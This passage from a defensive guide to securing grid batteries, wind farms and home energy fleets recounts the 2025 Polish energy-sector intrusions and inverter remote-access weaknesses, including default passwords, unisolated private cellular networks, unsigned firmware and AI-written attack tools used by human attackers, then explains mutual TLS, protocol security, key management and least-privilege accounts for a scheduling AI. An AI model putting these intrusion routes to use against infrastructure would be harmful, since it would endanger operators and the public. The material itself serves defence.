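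CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* traces the damage at the farms to the substation where each farm connects to the grid. These substations normally have no staff. A controller called a remote terminal unit sends data to the local grid company and carries out the company's commands. Each substation also has protective relays, a computer with an operator screen, and a single device that serves as both the firewall and the entry point for remote maintenance.

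That entrance was the first defence to fail. At every site it could be reached from the internet and accepted a password without a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Some of the boxes had also been vulnerable to known attacks for long periods. Companies in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. CERT Polska could not determine whether this happened, because the attackers reset the boxes and erased their logs.

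Many of the farms had divided their networks into zones, which should have contained the intruders. But the attackers had taken over the device that enforced the division, and as its administrators they could give themselves access to every zone.

Behind it, much of the equipment still had default passwords. The attackers used these to load corrupted firmware onto remote terminal units of one make and to delete files from units of another make. In two cases they disabled protective relays through a default account that would have been turned off if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. They also reset every converter they could reach that linked older equipment to the network.

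The attackers logged in to the operator-screen computers that still had the password from their installation, and destroyed data. They failed to guess the password where someone had changed it, and did no damage there.

Checking updates for the manufacturer's digital signature could also have stopped the corrupted firmware. Newer versions of the terminal units can do this, but the owners have to switch the check on, and none had. Even if they had, it might have failed, because it had a flaw that the manufacturer fixed only in a later version.

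The farms kept generating throughout, but the grid companies could no longer see or command them. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, although the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped generating.

The larger heat plant serves nearly half a million customers, and its remote access had the same weakness. Suspicious activity began there in March 2025, and by July someone had copied the company's user account database. On 29 December the attackers started a data-wiping program on more than 100 computers. Security software detected the program altering decoy files and stopped it.

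CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely match those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. No one had publicly attributed a destructive attack to this group before.

### From a wind farm to a heat plant

The smaller heat plant supplies 50,000 residents. At about 7:00 on the same morning, its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped, but staff restored them before any customer lost heat or electricity. After an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reported that the attackers had come in from one of the wind farms.

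The two sites had a grid company in common. Each had a device with a SIM card on the private cellular network that the company uses to exchange data with power plants. Such a network, also called a private APN, is a part of a mobile company's network that only selected SIM cards can join. Owners tend to trust it because it is separate from the internet.

| Place | Defence that failed | Who could have repaired it |
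|---|---|---|
| Wind farm's remote access | No second factor on a login that faced the internet | Wind farm |
| Wind farm's cellular router | The farm's network could reach the router's administration functions; the grid company had set no rule about them | Wind farm and grid company |
| Private cellular network | No isolation, so any device could contact any other | Grid company |
| Heat plant's cellular controller | Administration page open to the private network, with the default password | Heat plant |
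| Heat plant's internal network | The cellular controller could reach the systems that run the plant | Heat plant |
| Turbine and water treatment controllers | They accepted a stop command that arrived by this route | Heat plant |

Each party had secured some part of this route. The grid company required its commands to travel the last stretch over a serial cable, to make it harder for an intruder at a power plant to get into its systems. The wind farm's contractor had changed the router's default password, and CERT Polska could not determine how the attackers obtained the new one. The heat plant's main firewall withstood two rounds of password guesses three days apart, but the attackers had already got behind it by then.

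The attackers began searching the private network on 18 December and spent a week exploring the heat plant, including a Sunday and Christmas Day. On 29 December they became active at about 5:30. They stopped three Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery, and locked them with a password. They also made seven converters and three network switches unreachable.

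CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private cellular network in this way. But when it asked other Polish organisations with such networks, it often found the same lack of isolation, and it believes the problem exists in other countries too.

A list of routes at the heat plant might have described the cellular controller as "the grid company's link" and shown only the grid company at the other end. Anyone following the link outwards, as in the third step, would have had to ask who else was on the network. The example operator should ask its own grid company the same question and get the answer in writing.

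### The manufacturer's route

Manufacturers need some access to equipment after they sell it, to correct faults and honour warranties. The same access lets them, or anyone who breaks into their systems, change or stop the equipment. The evidence in two much-discussed cases involving Chinese-made inverters is weaker than many retellings suggest.

In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed an error message telling owners to contact their dealer. In heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye confirms that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and display the message when the check fails. Deye says its contracts forbid distributors from selling models in the United States that lack American safety certification. Sol-Ark, an American brand for which Deye supplies hardware and software, attributes the incident to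 unauthorised sales of Deye-branded inverters and says it has no control over what Deye does.

Other points remain in dispute. Deye says "a few inverters" were affected, all in the United States, and denies that it controlled any of them remotely. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports a wider area and says that only Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working. BornCity corrected an early claim that inverters sold by Sol-Ark had also stopped.

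It makes little difference to an owner whether an employee at Deye sent a command or an automatic rule stopped the inverters, because either way the equipment stopped as a result of the manufacturer's decision. If inverters without an internet connection did keep working, the check probably depended on an answer from a server, and anyone who took over that server could also stop the inverters. The example operator should therefore ask each manufacturer which conditions make a device stop and what the device does if it cannot reach the manufacturer.

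Blocking a manufacturer's known addresses may not keep its updates out. Some Deye microinverters in Germany lacked a relay that the grid rules require, and Deye offered owners an external one. Some owners instead blocked the addresses of Deye's update servers. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that the updates, which Deye had a legitimate reason to send, then apparently came from other addresses, after which inverters without the relay stopped supplying power. A firewall that permits only listed destinations would have been safer than blocking known addresses.

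The second case began on 14 May 2025 with a Reuters report, which TechCentral republished. Two unnamed people said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of them said that such devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A hidden radio would be serious because it would bypass the owner's firewall. But the two people named no manufacturers and gave no numbers. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for named sources.

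The US Department of Energy then had its laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Nichola Groom of Reuters, who saw the report of 20 January 2026, writes that the department found "no definitive evidence" of wireless functions added with malicious intent. Two inverters differed from their documentation, and the department considered both differences unintentional and harmless.

This makes it less likely that hidden radios are widespread, but does not rule out rare ones. If one inverter in 20 contained such a part, a random sample of 30 would have a 21% chance (0.95^30) of including none of them. The inspection also does not settle the claim about batteries. A separate report of undocumented parts in Denmark turned out to be about other energy equipment, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese solar* (2026). DW reported in 2026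 that there was no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

The Department of Energy's advice is useful whether or not inverters contain hidden parts. Documentation often lists only the communication features that are switched on, so owners should check which features each inverter has and disable those they do not need. They should also read the contract, which often lets the manufacturer connect "as required".

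Documented access has had well-established weaknesses, and not only at Chinese companies. EG4, an American company, ran a remote service in which someone who knew an inverter's serial number could find its PIN by trial and error, according to CISA's *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)*. EG4 corrected this on its servers in April 2025. Researchers could also obtain valid access tokens for any account on Solarman, a monitoring platform that many inverter brands share. Idaho National Laboratory notes that Solarman claims to be responsible for 195 GW of capacity, almost a thousand times the power of the example operator's homes.

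pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) describes a third case, in which researchers used AI models to analyse a microinverter's firmware. They found that the manufacturer's cloud could not distinguish a genuine device from an imitation. The checks on updates also failed, so the researchers could make inverters install altered firmware that gave them complete control. Forescout's findings on inverter fleets, described earlier, fit the same pattern. On this evidence, the example operator should worry more about the remote access it knows of than about hidden radios.

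### Attack tools written by AI

The microinverter researchers said that AI helped them find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers can use it too. CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote most of the data-wiping script used at the Polish manufacturing company. The script was not especially good. Its method of overwriting files seemed designed for speed but was slower than overwriting everything.

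By August 2026 attackers were using AI to attack industrial controllers directly. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, describes attackers who search the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers. They use AI to write tools that can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program, and they disguise these tools as ordinary monitoring software. Energy is among the sectors they target most. The three controllers that stopped at the Polish heat plant belong to the same S7 family, although the advisory does not connect the two campaigns.

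The agencies assess this activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They warn that AI has greatly reduced the skill and time an attacker needs. They add that owners who leave remote access to a contractor may not realise that their controllers are visible from the internet. The example operator therefore needs to check from outside its network which of its addresses respond, rather than rely on the contractor's assurance.

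The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes attacks in which AI agents carry out several phases of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) These attacks have affected several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The warning covers computer systems in general and does not specifically mention energy controls. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they targeted, but that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools.

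The FBI warns that the automated attacks combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrator rights, much as the attackers did by hand in Poland. It therefore advises organisations to start with weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, instead of working through a general list by severity. An open administration page on a cellular router might rank low on a general list, but it ranks high on the route list because attackers can reach the turbine through it.

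Automated attacks are also much faster than those by people. The Polish attackers took eleven days from their first search of the private network to the damage at the heat plant. An automated attack could leave the operator far less time, so a yearly review of the routes is too slow. The operator should update the list whenever someone adds a device, an account or a contractor, and repeat the check from outside at least weekly.

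### Closing and narrowing the routes

The cheapest measure is to remove what nobody uses, such as old accounts, forgotten SIM cards and the radios in inverters that already have a cable. For the remaining routes, CISA recommends zero trust, in which a system checks each request wherever it comes from, and its designers assume that an intruder is already inside. CISA does not want owners to copy office security into OT unchanged. A check that locks out an engineer in an emergency can be dangerous, so owners need emergency accounts, with strict records of their use.

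**Segmentation.** Network segmentation divides a network into zones and permits only listed connections between them. CISA recommends drawing the zones according to what the equipment does, and making each zone able to keep working if the others fail. At the example operator's grid battery, the list of permitted connections could be this short:

- The site controller exchanges setpoints and their confirmations with the energy management system.
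- The site controller sends power values to the inverters and reads the battery management system.
- The grid company's terminal sends the site controller a limit on output.
- Meters and logs send data out of the site.
- A maintenance computer reaches the relays and the battery management system, but only while a duty engineer has opened that connection.

The firewall drops everything else. The relay and cell protection settings should have their own zone, because changing them could cause a fire, the worst outcome in the operator's ranking. Given the events in Poland, the operator should also avoid using the same device to admit remote users and separate the zones. Two devices with different administrator passwords would force an intruder to break in twice. CISA also advises keeping OT user accounts separate from office accounts, so that an intruder who steals the office account database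 cannot use it to get into the plant.

**Isolation on shared networks.** On a private cellular network of 500 devices without isolation, 124,750 pairs of devices (500 × 499 / 2) can contact each other. The grid company needs only 500 connections, one between each device and its own control system. With isolation switched on, the network blocks all other connections.

The example operator cannot change this setting on the grid company's network, but it can follow CERT Polska's advice and treat any network outside its control like the internet. That means placing its own firewall between the cellular device and the battery, allowing only the connections the grid company needs, and closing the device's administration page on that side. The operator's own backup router needs the same protections.

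**Outbound-only connections.** The site controller can fetch its setpoints over a connection that it opens to the operator's server. The site firewall can then refuse all incoming connections, so someone scanning the internet finds no login page. Home batteries usually work this way already, because household routers block incoming connections. An attacker who takes over the server can still send a harmful setpoint through the connection that the site has opened.

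**One-way links.** A data diode lets data pass in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of a fibre and only a light sensor at the other, so no software can send a message back through it. It suits meter readings and logs, and can keep an intruder in the forecasting system from using the meter connection to reach the battery. The operator can send all its readings out through a diode and leave one narrow path for incoming setpoints, which is much easier to monitor than a general two-way connection.

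A contractor's maintenance connection should stay closed until it is needed. The contractor requests a time and states the purpose, a duty engineer opens the connection, and it closes automatically when that time ends. CISA recommends routing all these connections through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entrance for remote users, requires a second factor and records the session. If the contractor needs two hours a month, the connection is open for 24 hours a year, or less than 0.3% of the time. An intruder who already controls the contractor's laptop can still wait for the next session, so the contractor should have access only to the devices that need work that day.

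CISA warns that the approval has to be quick, or staff will set up unofficial ways in. The jump host and firewalls also need security updates more often than other OT equipment, because the rest of the site depends on them. The owner can usually install the updates without stopping the battery if a second device can take over in the meantime.

**Firmware and the manufacturer's cloud.** At the grid battery, the operator can block the manufacturer's permanent connection and test updates before installing them itself. It can't do this for the homes, so it needs an agreement with the manufacturer. The agreement should name the people and systems that can send commands or updates, require notice of each update, and have updates sent to one group of homes at a time. If a faulty update goes to a first group of 40 homes, five technicians can repair the damage in a day by visiting eight homes each.

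Such an agreement protects against mistakes, but an intruder in the manufacturer's update service could ignore the groups and update all 40,000 homes at once. It would be safer if each home gateway refused an update until the operator had also approved it, because the intruder would then have to break into both companies' systems. Not every manufacturer will offer this for an existing product, so the operator should ask for it before buying more batteries.

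## Authenticating devices and protecting commands in transit

A home gateway can refuse updates the operator has not approved only if it can verify who sent them. Devices also need to verify who sent each setpoint on every route the operator leaves open, but many industrial protocols give them no way to do so. The protocols' designers assumed that only the plant's own staff could reach the cable, so a device acts on any correctly formatted message. Secure versions have existed since the early 2000s, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, but many sites still run the old ones.

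### How two machines authenticate each other

The usual method is mutual Transport Layer Security (TLS), in which both sides of a connection prove their identity. TLS also protects web pages, but there normally only the website proves its identity.

Each machine has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share with anyone. It signs a message by using the private key to calculate a value that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make it. A certificate is a small file that links a machine's name to its public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that both sides trust, signs this file.

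Suppose the site controller at the example operator's grid battery connects to the energy management system to fetch a setpoint:

1. Each machine sends the other a random number and a temporary public key that it made for this connection.
2. Each combines its own temporary private key with the other's temporary public key. Both arrive at the same secret and derive session keys from it.
3. The energy management system sends its certificate. The controller checks the authority's signature, using a copy of the authority's public key that the installer loaded. It also checks the name and the expiry date.
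4. The energy management system signs a summary of everything the two have exchanged so far, and the controller checks that signature with the public key in the certificate. Someone who had merely copied the certificate, which is not secret, would fail here.
5. The controller sends its own certificate and signature, and the energy management system makes the same checks.
6. The energy management system sends "discharge at 20 MW" in encrypted form with a tag, a short code calculated from the message and a session key. The controller recalculates the tag and discards the message if the two differ.

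Older versions of TLS use a slightly different order. The second step uses a method called Diffie-Hellman. Both machines start with the same fixed point G on a mathematical curve. The controller generates a secret number a and sends aG, and the energy management system generates its own secret number b and sends bG. Each multiplies the point it received by its own number, so both get abG. An eavesdropper sees aG and bG but has no practical way to work out a or b with today's computers.

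The machines discard a and b afterwards, so a thief who later steals a private key cannot decrypt recorded traffic. *Recommendations for Trust and Encryption in DER Interoperability Standards* (Obert, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works in IEEE 2030.5, the default protocol between Californian utilities and solar inverters or batteries. The protocol's authentication tags are 64 bits long, so a forger's guess has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being correct, or about 1 in 18 quintillion.

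A successful exchange proves that the other machine can use the private key that belongs to its certificate, and that nobody altered the message in transit. It does not prove that the sender has not been compromised or that the command is sensible. An attacker who has taken over the energy management system can send "charge at 100 MW" at 18:00 with a valid authentication tag.

The proof also covers only one connection. The site controller can verify that the setpoint came from the energy management system, but not whether the AI chose it. The committee responsible for the utility protocol DNP3 ran into this problem when it tried to authenticate the individual users of a control station. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (2019) explains that the station had to know every user's key, so it could impersonate any of them. The committee decided to remove the feature.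 For the site controller to verify the original sender, that sender has to sign the command with a key that no machine in between holds.

### What the common protocols protect

The table compares the protocols an energy asset is likely to use. IEC 62351 is a separate security standard that covers both IEC protocols.

| Protocol and typical use | Who proves its identity | Protection of messages | What older equipment does instead |
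|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus Security: site controller to inverters and meters | Both sides, with certificates | TLS encrypts them and reveals changes | Plain Modbus: obeys anyone who can reach the device |
| DNP3 without secure authentication: grid company to substation | Nobody | A checksum catches accidental errors only | The same, often over a private network or encrypted tunnel |
| DNP3 with secure authentication | Control station and device, with a shared key | A code reveals changes; anyone on the line can read the contents | Falls back to plain DNP3 |
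| IEC 60870-5-104 with IEC 62351: grid company to substation | Both sides, with certificates | TLS | Plain messages over a private network or encrypted tunnel |
| IEC 61850 with IEC 62351: inside and between substations | Both sides, with certificates; for fast protection messages, any member of a group that shares a key | TLS; fast messages carry an authentication code | Plain messages on a closed substation network |
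| IEEE 2030.5: utility to aggregator, inverter or battery | Both sides, with certificates | TLS | A gateway translates to Modbus |
| OpenADR 3: utility to aggregator or building | Server with a certificate; client with an identifier and a secret | TLS | OpenADR 2.0b, with certificates on both sides |
| OCPP: charging company to car charger | Depends on the security profile, from charger only to both sides | TLS in profiles 2 and 3, none in profile 1 | OCPP 1.6 without its security additions: neither authentication nor encryption |

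Modbus dates from 1979 and is still the protocol most likely to connect the example operator's site controller to its inverters. The Modbus Organization's *Modbus Security* describes the secure version, which adds TLS and uses network port 802 instead of 502. SunSpec Alliance's *Secure SunSpec Modbus* (2026) builds on this approach in a specification for solar and battery equipment. The alliance, an industry group, approved the specification in December 2025 but published a trial version of the certification tests only in May 2026, so a buyer should ask for evidence that a product has passed them.

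The specification also puts a role in each certificate. An aggregator's certificate can allow the aggregator to read measurements and set power but not to change protection settings.

DNP3 is the most widely used utility protocol in North America, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. When secure authentication is switched on, a device that receives a critical command replies with a challenge. The control station must answer with a code calculated from the command, the challenge and the shared key. The device's own configuration determines which operations count as critical, according to *Secure Authentication*, the manual for the WinCC OA control system, so an owner should check that setpoints are included.

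DNP3 secure authentication leaves message contents readable, and Trout, a security vendor, warns that a compliance checklist is wrong to count it as encryption. Readable contents may be acceptable for a setpoint, since a forged command does far more harm than an overheard one. CISA advises owners to sign OT messages broadly and to encrypt selected ones, such as those that carry passwords or keys. Leaving signed messages readable also lets the owner's monitoring tools keep working. The example operator should still encrypt the battery's schedule, because a trader could profit from it.

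For the two IEC protocols, Fries (2022) of Siemens describes how both sides can authenticate with certificates and how a device can be restricted to a list of accepted certificates. An owner who orders "IEC 61850" equipment without specifying IEC 62351 may receive equipment with neither feature.

OpenADR, by contrast, has loosened its certificate requirements. Its previous version required certificates from both sides, which *Intro to OpenADR 3* (Bienert, Sandoval and Nordman, 2025) calls expensive and suitable only for systems that technical experts manage. In version 3, only the server needs a certificate, according to the OpenADR Alliance's *Deep Dive in OpenADR 3.0*. The client exchanges its identifier and secret for a short-lived access token. This is reasonable for a thermostat, but a secret that someone can copy from a configuration file is weaker protection for a 200 MW link than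 a private key that never leaves a chip. The OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR 3 for DER Grid Code Management and Building Operating Envelopes* (2025) lists mutual TLS as a supported option, and the example operator should ask its utility for it.

The same protocol can publish electricity prices, which anyone may read without logging in. A client reading them must still check the server's certificate to rule out a false price feed.

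How well OCPP protects commands depends on which security profile the owner chooses. Profile 1 gives the charger a password but does not authenticate the central system, so WinCC OA's *OCPP Security* limits it to trusted networks. Under profile 1, an intruder on the connection at the car park with 40 chargers could pose as the central system and remove the shared power limit. Profile 2 adds TLS and a certificate for the central system, and profile 3 adds a certificate for the charger.

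The Open Charge Alliance's *OCPP 1.6 Security Whitepaper (4th edition)* (2026) describes how older chargers can also use these protections. But the alliance's *OCPP Security Operations Guide* (2026) concedes that the specification's security requirements have not been enough to make vendors build secure products.

### One key for the fleet or one per home

A manufacturer can save effort by loading the same secret key into every home gateway, but a key extracted from one gateway then works for all of them. Suppose that each year someone extracts the key from one gateway in 10,000, perhaps by buying it second-hand and taking it apart. With 40,000 gateways, the example operator would expect four leaks a year, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9999^40,000, or 98%.

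The table also assumes that each technician visit costs $150 and that a chip with its own key costs $2 per gateway. It assumes 400 visits a day, as there would be after a bad firmware update.

| | One shared secret | One key pair per home |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost at manufacture | None | $80,000 |
| Power within reach after one leak | 200 MW | 5 kW |
| Power within reach after four leaks | 200 MW | 20 kW |
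| Gateways that need a new key after four leaks | 40,000 | 4 |
| Cost and time of the visits | $6 million, 100 working days | $600, less than a day |

The operator cannot safely replace a leaked shared secret over the internet, because a thief who has the old secret can impersonate the operator or a device. It has to visit the devices instead, and a single leak would cost 75 times as much as giving each device its own key.

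Giving each device its own key adds little work at the server. IEEE 2030.5 identifies each device by a fingerprint of its certificate, and the server accepts only the fingerprints on its list. A list of 40,000 fingerprints, at 20 bytes each, takes up 0.8 MB.

The standard also defines a 36-bit short fingerprint, which Obert and colleagues consider too short to identify devices globally. With 40,000 devices, about 800 million pairs are possible, and each pair has a 1 in 2^36 chance of sharing a short fingerprint. The chance of at least one match is about 1.2%, so the operator should use the long fingerprint.

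The private key of the operator's server remains a risk because all 40,000 gateways trust that server. An attacker who steals this key and can redirect the gateways' connections can command the whole fleet. The operator should keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without releasing the key.

### From the factory to replacement

A device's first identity usually comes from its manufacturer. A standard from the engineering association IEEE (2020) separates this initial identity from a local one that the owner adds later. The initial certificate proves that the gateway is a genuine product with a given serial number, while the local certificate proves that it belongs to the example operator's fleet. If the operator sells the equipment, it can cancel the local certificate without affecting the initial one.

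In IEEE 2030.5, a root authority can let each manufacturer run its own certificate authority. Obert and colleagues compare this to giving the manufacturer a passport printing press. In an Australian scheme that SwitchDin describes, certificates from one manufacturer's authority are valid with every participating network operator. A server that accepted any valid certificate would therefore accept devices unknown to its operator, so it needs its own list of known devices.

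**Key storage.** Someone with physical access to a device can easily extract a private key from ordinary memory. Obert and colleagues cite a challenge in which all 90 attempts to hide a key inside software failed. They recommend a secure element, a small chip that signs messages itself and can resist physical probing. Vendors sometimes instead offer ARM TrustZone, a protected area of the main processor. TrustZone makes a device's software harder to tamper with over the network, but it doesn't protect a stored key from someone with physical access. Even with a secure element, an intruder who controls the gateway's software can make the chip sign messages. The intruder loses that ability when the owner restores the software, whereas a copied key would keep working.

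**Renewal.** Expiring certificates let abandoned devices drop out of the system, but the operator has to renew certificates for devices still in use before they lapse. If it issues two-year certificates and renews each after one year, it renews about 110 a day. A gateway can then be offline for eleven months and still have time to renew. If 1% of renewals fail, staff have to look into about one home a day.

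Revoking a certificate means declaring it invalid before its end date. Web browsers can check whether a certificate has been revoked by consulting a published list or asking the issuing authority's server. IEEE 2030.5 prohibits both methods, and its certificates never expire. SunSpec Alliance's *SecureG & SunSpec Present 2030.5 PKI Rollout Updates* confirms that operators use their own lists of accepted devices to deal with compromised ones.

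Obert and colleagues describe problems with both central and local lists of revoked certificates. A device without internet access cannot check a central list, so it must either reject everyone, which interrupts service, or accept everyone, which lets an intruder in if they block access to the list. With separate local lists, a stolen certificate that one utility has blocked still works at another. There is also no effective way to stop a manufacturer's certificate authority that breaks the rules. They recommend creating revocation lists and replacing keys periodically, even where certificates don't expire.

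The local list is enough for the example operator to shut out a stolen device from one of its homes. The gateways connect only to the operator's server, so deleting the device's fingerprint blocks it at once. Revoking the server's old key is harder, because each gateway has to receive notice that the key is no longer valid.

Before installing the first gateway, the operator should prepare for the theft of the server's private key. Each gateway can store two public keys for the server, one in use and one whose private key stays offline in a safe. If someone steals the first private key, the operator uses the second to sign an order telling the gateways to stop trusting the first. It then issues new certificates and creates another spare. Without the spare, a gateway could not tell the operator's order from one the thief had signed.

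Algorithms also need replacing, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the public-key methods now in use. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) points out that secure communication often depends on these methods even where stronger shared-key encryption protects most of the data. Obert and colleagues noted that IEEE 2030.5 devices may stay in service for more than 25 years and that the standard allowed no alternative algorithms.

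The replacements also produce larger signatures. An ML-DSA signature, which the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024, is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the current method in IEEE 2030.5. A buyer should ask whether the manufacturer can change the algorithm through an update and whether the device has enough spare memory for the new one.

### Replayed commands and wrong clocks

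An intruder who cannot forge a command may record a genuine one and send it again. For example, an operator might tell a grid battery at noon to charge at 100 MW, which is harmless when solar power is plentiful. If the intruder resent that message at 18:00, its signature would still be valid, and the battery would draw 100 MW from a grid that is short of power.

TLS stops this on a live connection, because each connection has new keys and each message a number that the receiver checks. In DNP3 the random challenge does the same job, since an old answer does not fit a new challenge. The gap lies in commands that wait somewhere outside such a connection, for example in a queue on a server or in a gateway that was offline. A signed command should therefore contain a serial number n and an expiry time, and the device should accept it only if:

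- n is greater than the number of the last command it accepted
- the current time is before the expiry time

The device's permanent memory must hold the number of the last command it accepted. Otherwise an intruder could cut the power, wait for the device to restart and replay old commands. Command numbers prevent repeats but not delays, since a command that an intruder held back for six hours still has a new number. An expiry time on each command lets the device reject delayed ones, but only if its clock is correct.

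An inexpensive quartz clock can drift by 50 parts per million, which is 4.3 seconds a day or 26 minutes a year. If commands are valid for five minutes, a home gateway that never corrects its clock could be off by that much after ten weeks. The gateway rejects good commands if its clock is fast and accepts expired ones if it is slow. After a power cut, some devices restart with a date years in the past, so every certificate appears not yet valid.

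Devices therefore get the time from a server, which gives intruders another route to the controls. Obert and colleagues warn that an intruder who impersonates the server can make expired certificates look valid. A false date far in the future may be worse for the example operator. All 40,000 gateways would reject the operator's certificate as expired, and it would lose control of 200 MW without the intruder accessing any key.

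The gateways should accept time only from servers they can authenticate, for example with Network Time Security, and should compare the times from several servers. A gateway should also refuse to set its clock to a time earlier than the last one it saved, and should report any jump of more than a few minutes.

A device that can both send and receive messages does not need an accurate clock. It sends a random number and accepts only a signed command that contains this number and arrives within, say, ten seconds on its own timer, an interval that even a poor clock can measure.

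### Signed firmware

Protecting setpoints is of little use if anyone can replace the software that checks them. Obert and colleagues note that IEEE 2030.5 does not cover firmware updates, so a device may use mutual TLS for commands but download its firmware over an unprotected connection. In its operations guide, the Open Charge Alliance tells charger manufacturers to avoid this.

To sign firmware, the manufacturer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, and signs it with a private key. The device recalculates the hash and checks the signature before it installs the file. It should repeat the check every time it starts, a practice called secure boot, in case someone has changed the memory since. The attacks in Poland showed that the owner also has to confirm that the check is switched on.

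An old firmware version with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so the device must also refuse any version number lower than the one it is running. This prevents the owner from going back to the previous version when an update is faulty. The manufacturer then has to release the old code again under a higher number, and the operator should ask how quickly it can do so.

A thief with the manufacturer's signing key could still sign anything, so the manufacturer should keep the key offline and require two employees to use it. The operator can approve each home update by adding a second signature after testing the file on a few of its own gateways.

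### Passwords and second factors

People cannot calculate signatures and they reuse passwords, so they need multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, usually something the person has. A code from a phone is much better than a password alone, but an attacker can use a false login page to capture the code and pass it on within seconds. A hardware security key resists this because it signs a challenge that includes the site's address, so a signature made for the false site does not work at the real one. CISA directs OT owners to its guidance on such phishing-resistant methods.

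Many relays and controllers cannot require a second factor, so the jump host has to require it. That check must actually restrict access. CERT Polska found that the remote-access portal at the larger Polish heat plant had stored some users' passwords for the next computer, so anyone who got into the portal could log in to that computer without knowing them. Programs cannot use a phone as a second factor, so they need a private key stored in hardware instead of a password in a file.

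Default passwords are the easiest weakness to remove. The operator can refuse to accept a new site until someone has tried the manufacturer's default on every device and failed to log in. The operator has to repeat the check after repairs, because a factory reset often restores the default. It is better if the manufacturer ships each device with its own random password, which no one can calculate from the serial number.

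Short codes also need a limit on attempts. A program that makes ten guesses a second tries all one million six-digit PINs in 28 hours. If the device pauses for a minute after every five wrong guesses, the same search takes about 139 days, which leaves time for someone to respond to an alarm.

### Delay, expiry and old equipment

CISA interviewed owners and operators in five sectors, including energy, about why they do not use secure protocols. According to Help Net Security, they said that upgrading a component can cost as much as the component originally did, and most found certificates difficult to manage. Because field engineers look after the devices and security staff look after the certificates, it may be that neither group is responsible for renewals in practice.

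They also worried about delay. IEC 61850 allows some protection messages only 3 milliseconds from end to end, and an old device may not calculate a signature that fast. This is a good reason to treat those messages separately, for instance with a faster shared-key code on a closed network. Setpoints should still be protected. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel to the grid battery and back, setting up a TLS connection adds a one-time delay of roughly a tenth of a second, which is negligible for an optimiser that works in five-minute steps.

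The fleet is a harder case because all 40,000 gateways may reconnect at once after an internet failure. A server that can handle 500 new connections a second needs 80 seconds to admit them. If each gateway waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the server has to admit only about 67 a second, but some homes stay beyond the operator's control for longer. The operator should test a mass reconnection before it promises the grid company a fast response.

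An expired certificate could stop a plant, because a device that strictly enforces expiry dates will drop even an important safety message. Some of the operators CISA interviewed considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them once they had more confidence. Ignoring them is acceptable for a limited period if the device reports every expired certificate, still verifies the signature, and still checks the sender against its list of accepted senders. Safety functions such as protective relaying should never depend on a certificate. The operator also needs alarms that start months before the first expiry date and one named person responsible for renewals.

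Some devices are too old to support mutual TLS. A gateway in front of them can carry out the TLS exchange and pass the command on in plain Modbus. At the grid battery, one gateway could protect all 40 inverters for far less than the cost of replacing them.

The weak point is the connection between the gateway and the inverters, which still obey any message. At the grid battery, the inverters share a network, so an intruder who got into any device on it could command all 40 without entering the site. For a single home, Obert and colleagues report a convincing argument that the weakness adds no risk if the cable is only a few feet long, because an intruder who can touch the cable could just as easily operate the disconnect switch.

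Protection applied to the message itself can sometimes continue beyond the gateway. *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011) gives this as a reason for authenticating the command instead of the connection. The protection remains in place when the command moves from an internet link to a serial cable or a radio, whereas TLS ends where that conversion takes place. *Security Protocol for Modbus Serial Link* (2025), an IETF draft, proposes separate protection for Modbus on serial cables.

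Newer equipment can reintroduce the same weakness. The SunSpec Alliance allows a product to offer secure Modbus on one port and plain Modbus on another, so that owners can change over gradually. Until the owner closes the plain port, anyone who can reach it can bypass the certificate checks. The example operator should connect the gateway directly to the inverters, with no other device on that network, and use the firewall to block access to the plain port from everywhere else. The gateway then needs prompt security updates and a locked cabinet, because anyone who takes it over can control 100 MW of inverters.

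## Giving the AI its own identity and the fewest permissions

A site controller that checks certificates can verify which program sent a request for 20 MW. The account that program uses determines what it may request. An operator that lets an AI log in as one of the engineers loses much of its control over the AI, although this is the quickest way to connect it because the engineer's account already works.

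### Why the AI should not borrow an engineer's account

Suppose the example operator's scheduling AI logs in as the duty engineer. Someone first has to switch off the account's second factor, because a program cannot use it. The AI needs to change only the setpoints of the two assets, but staff accounts can also change their operating limits, so now the AI can too. The log shows the engineer's name beside every command, so after an incident nobody can establish which ones the person sent. The operator also cannot shut out the AI without shutting out the engineer, who may be trying to stop the battery at that moment.

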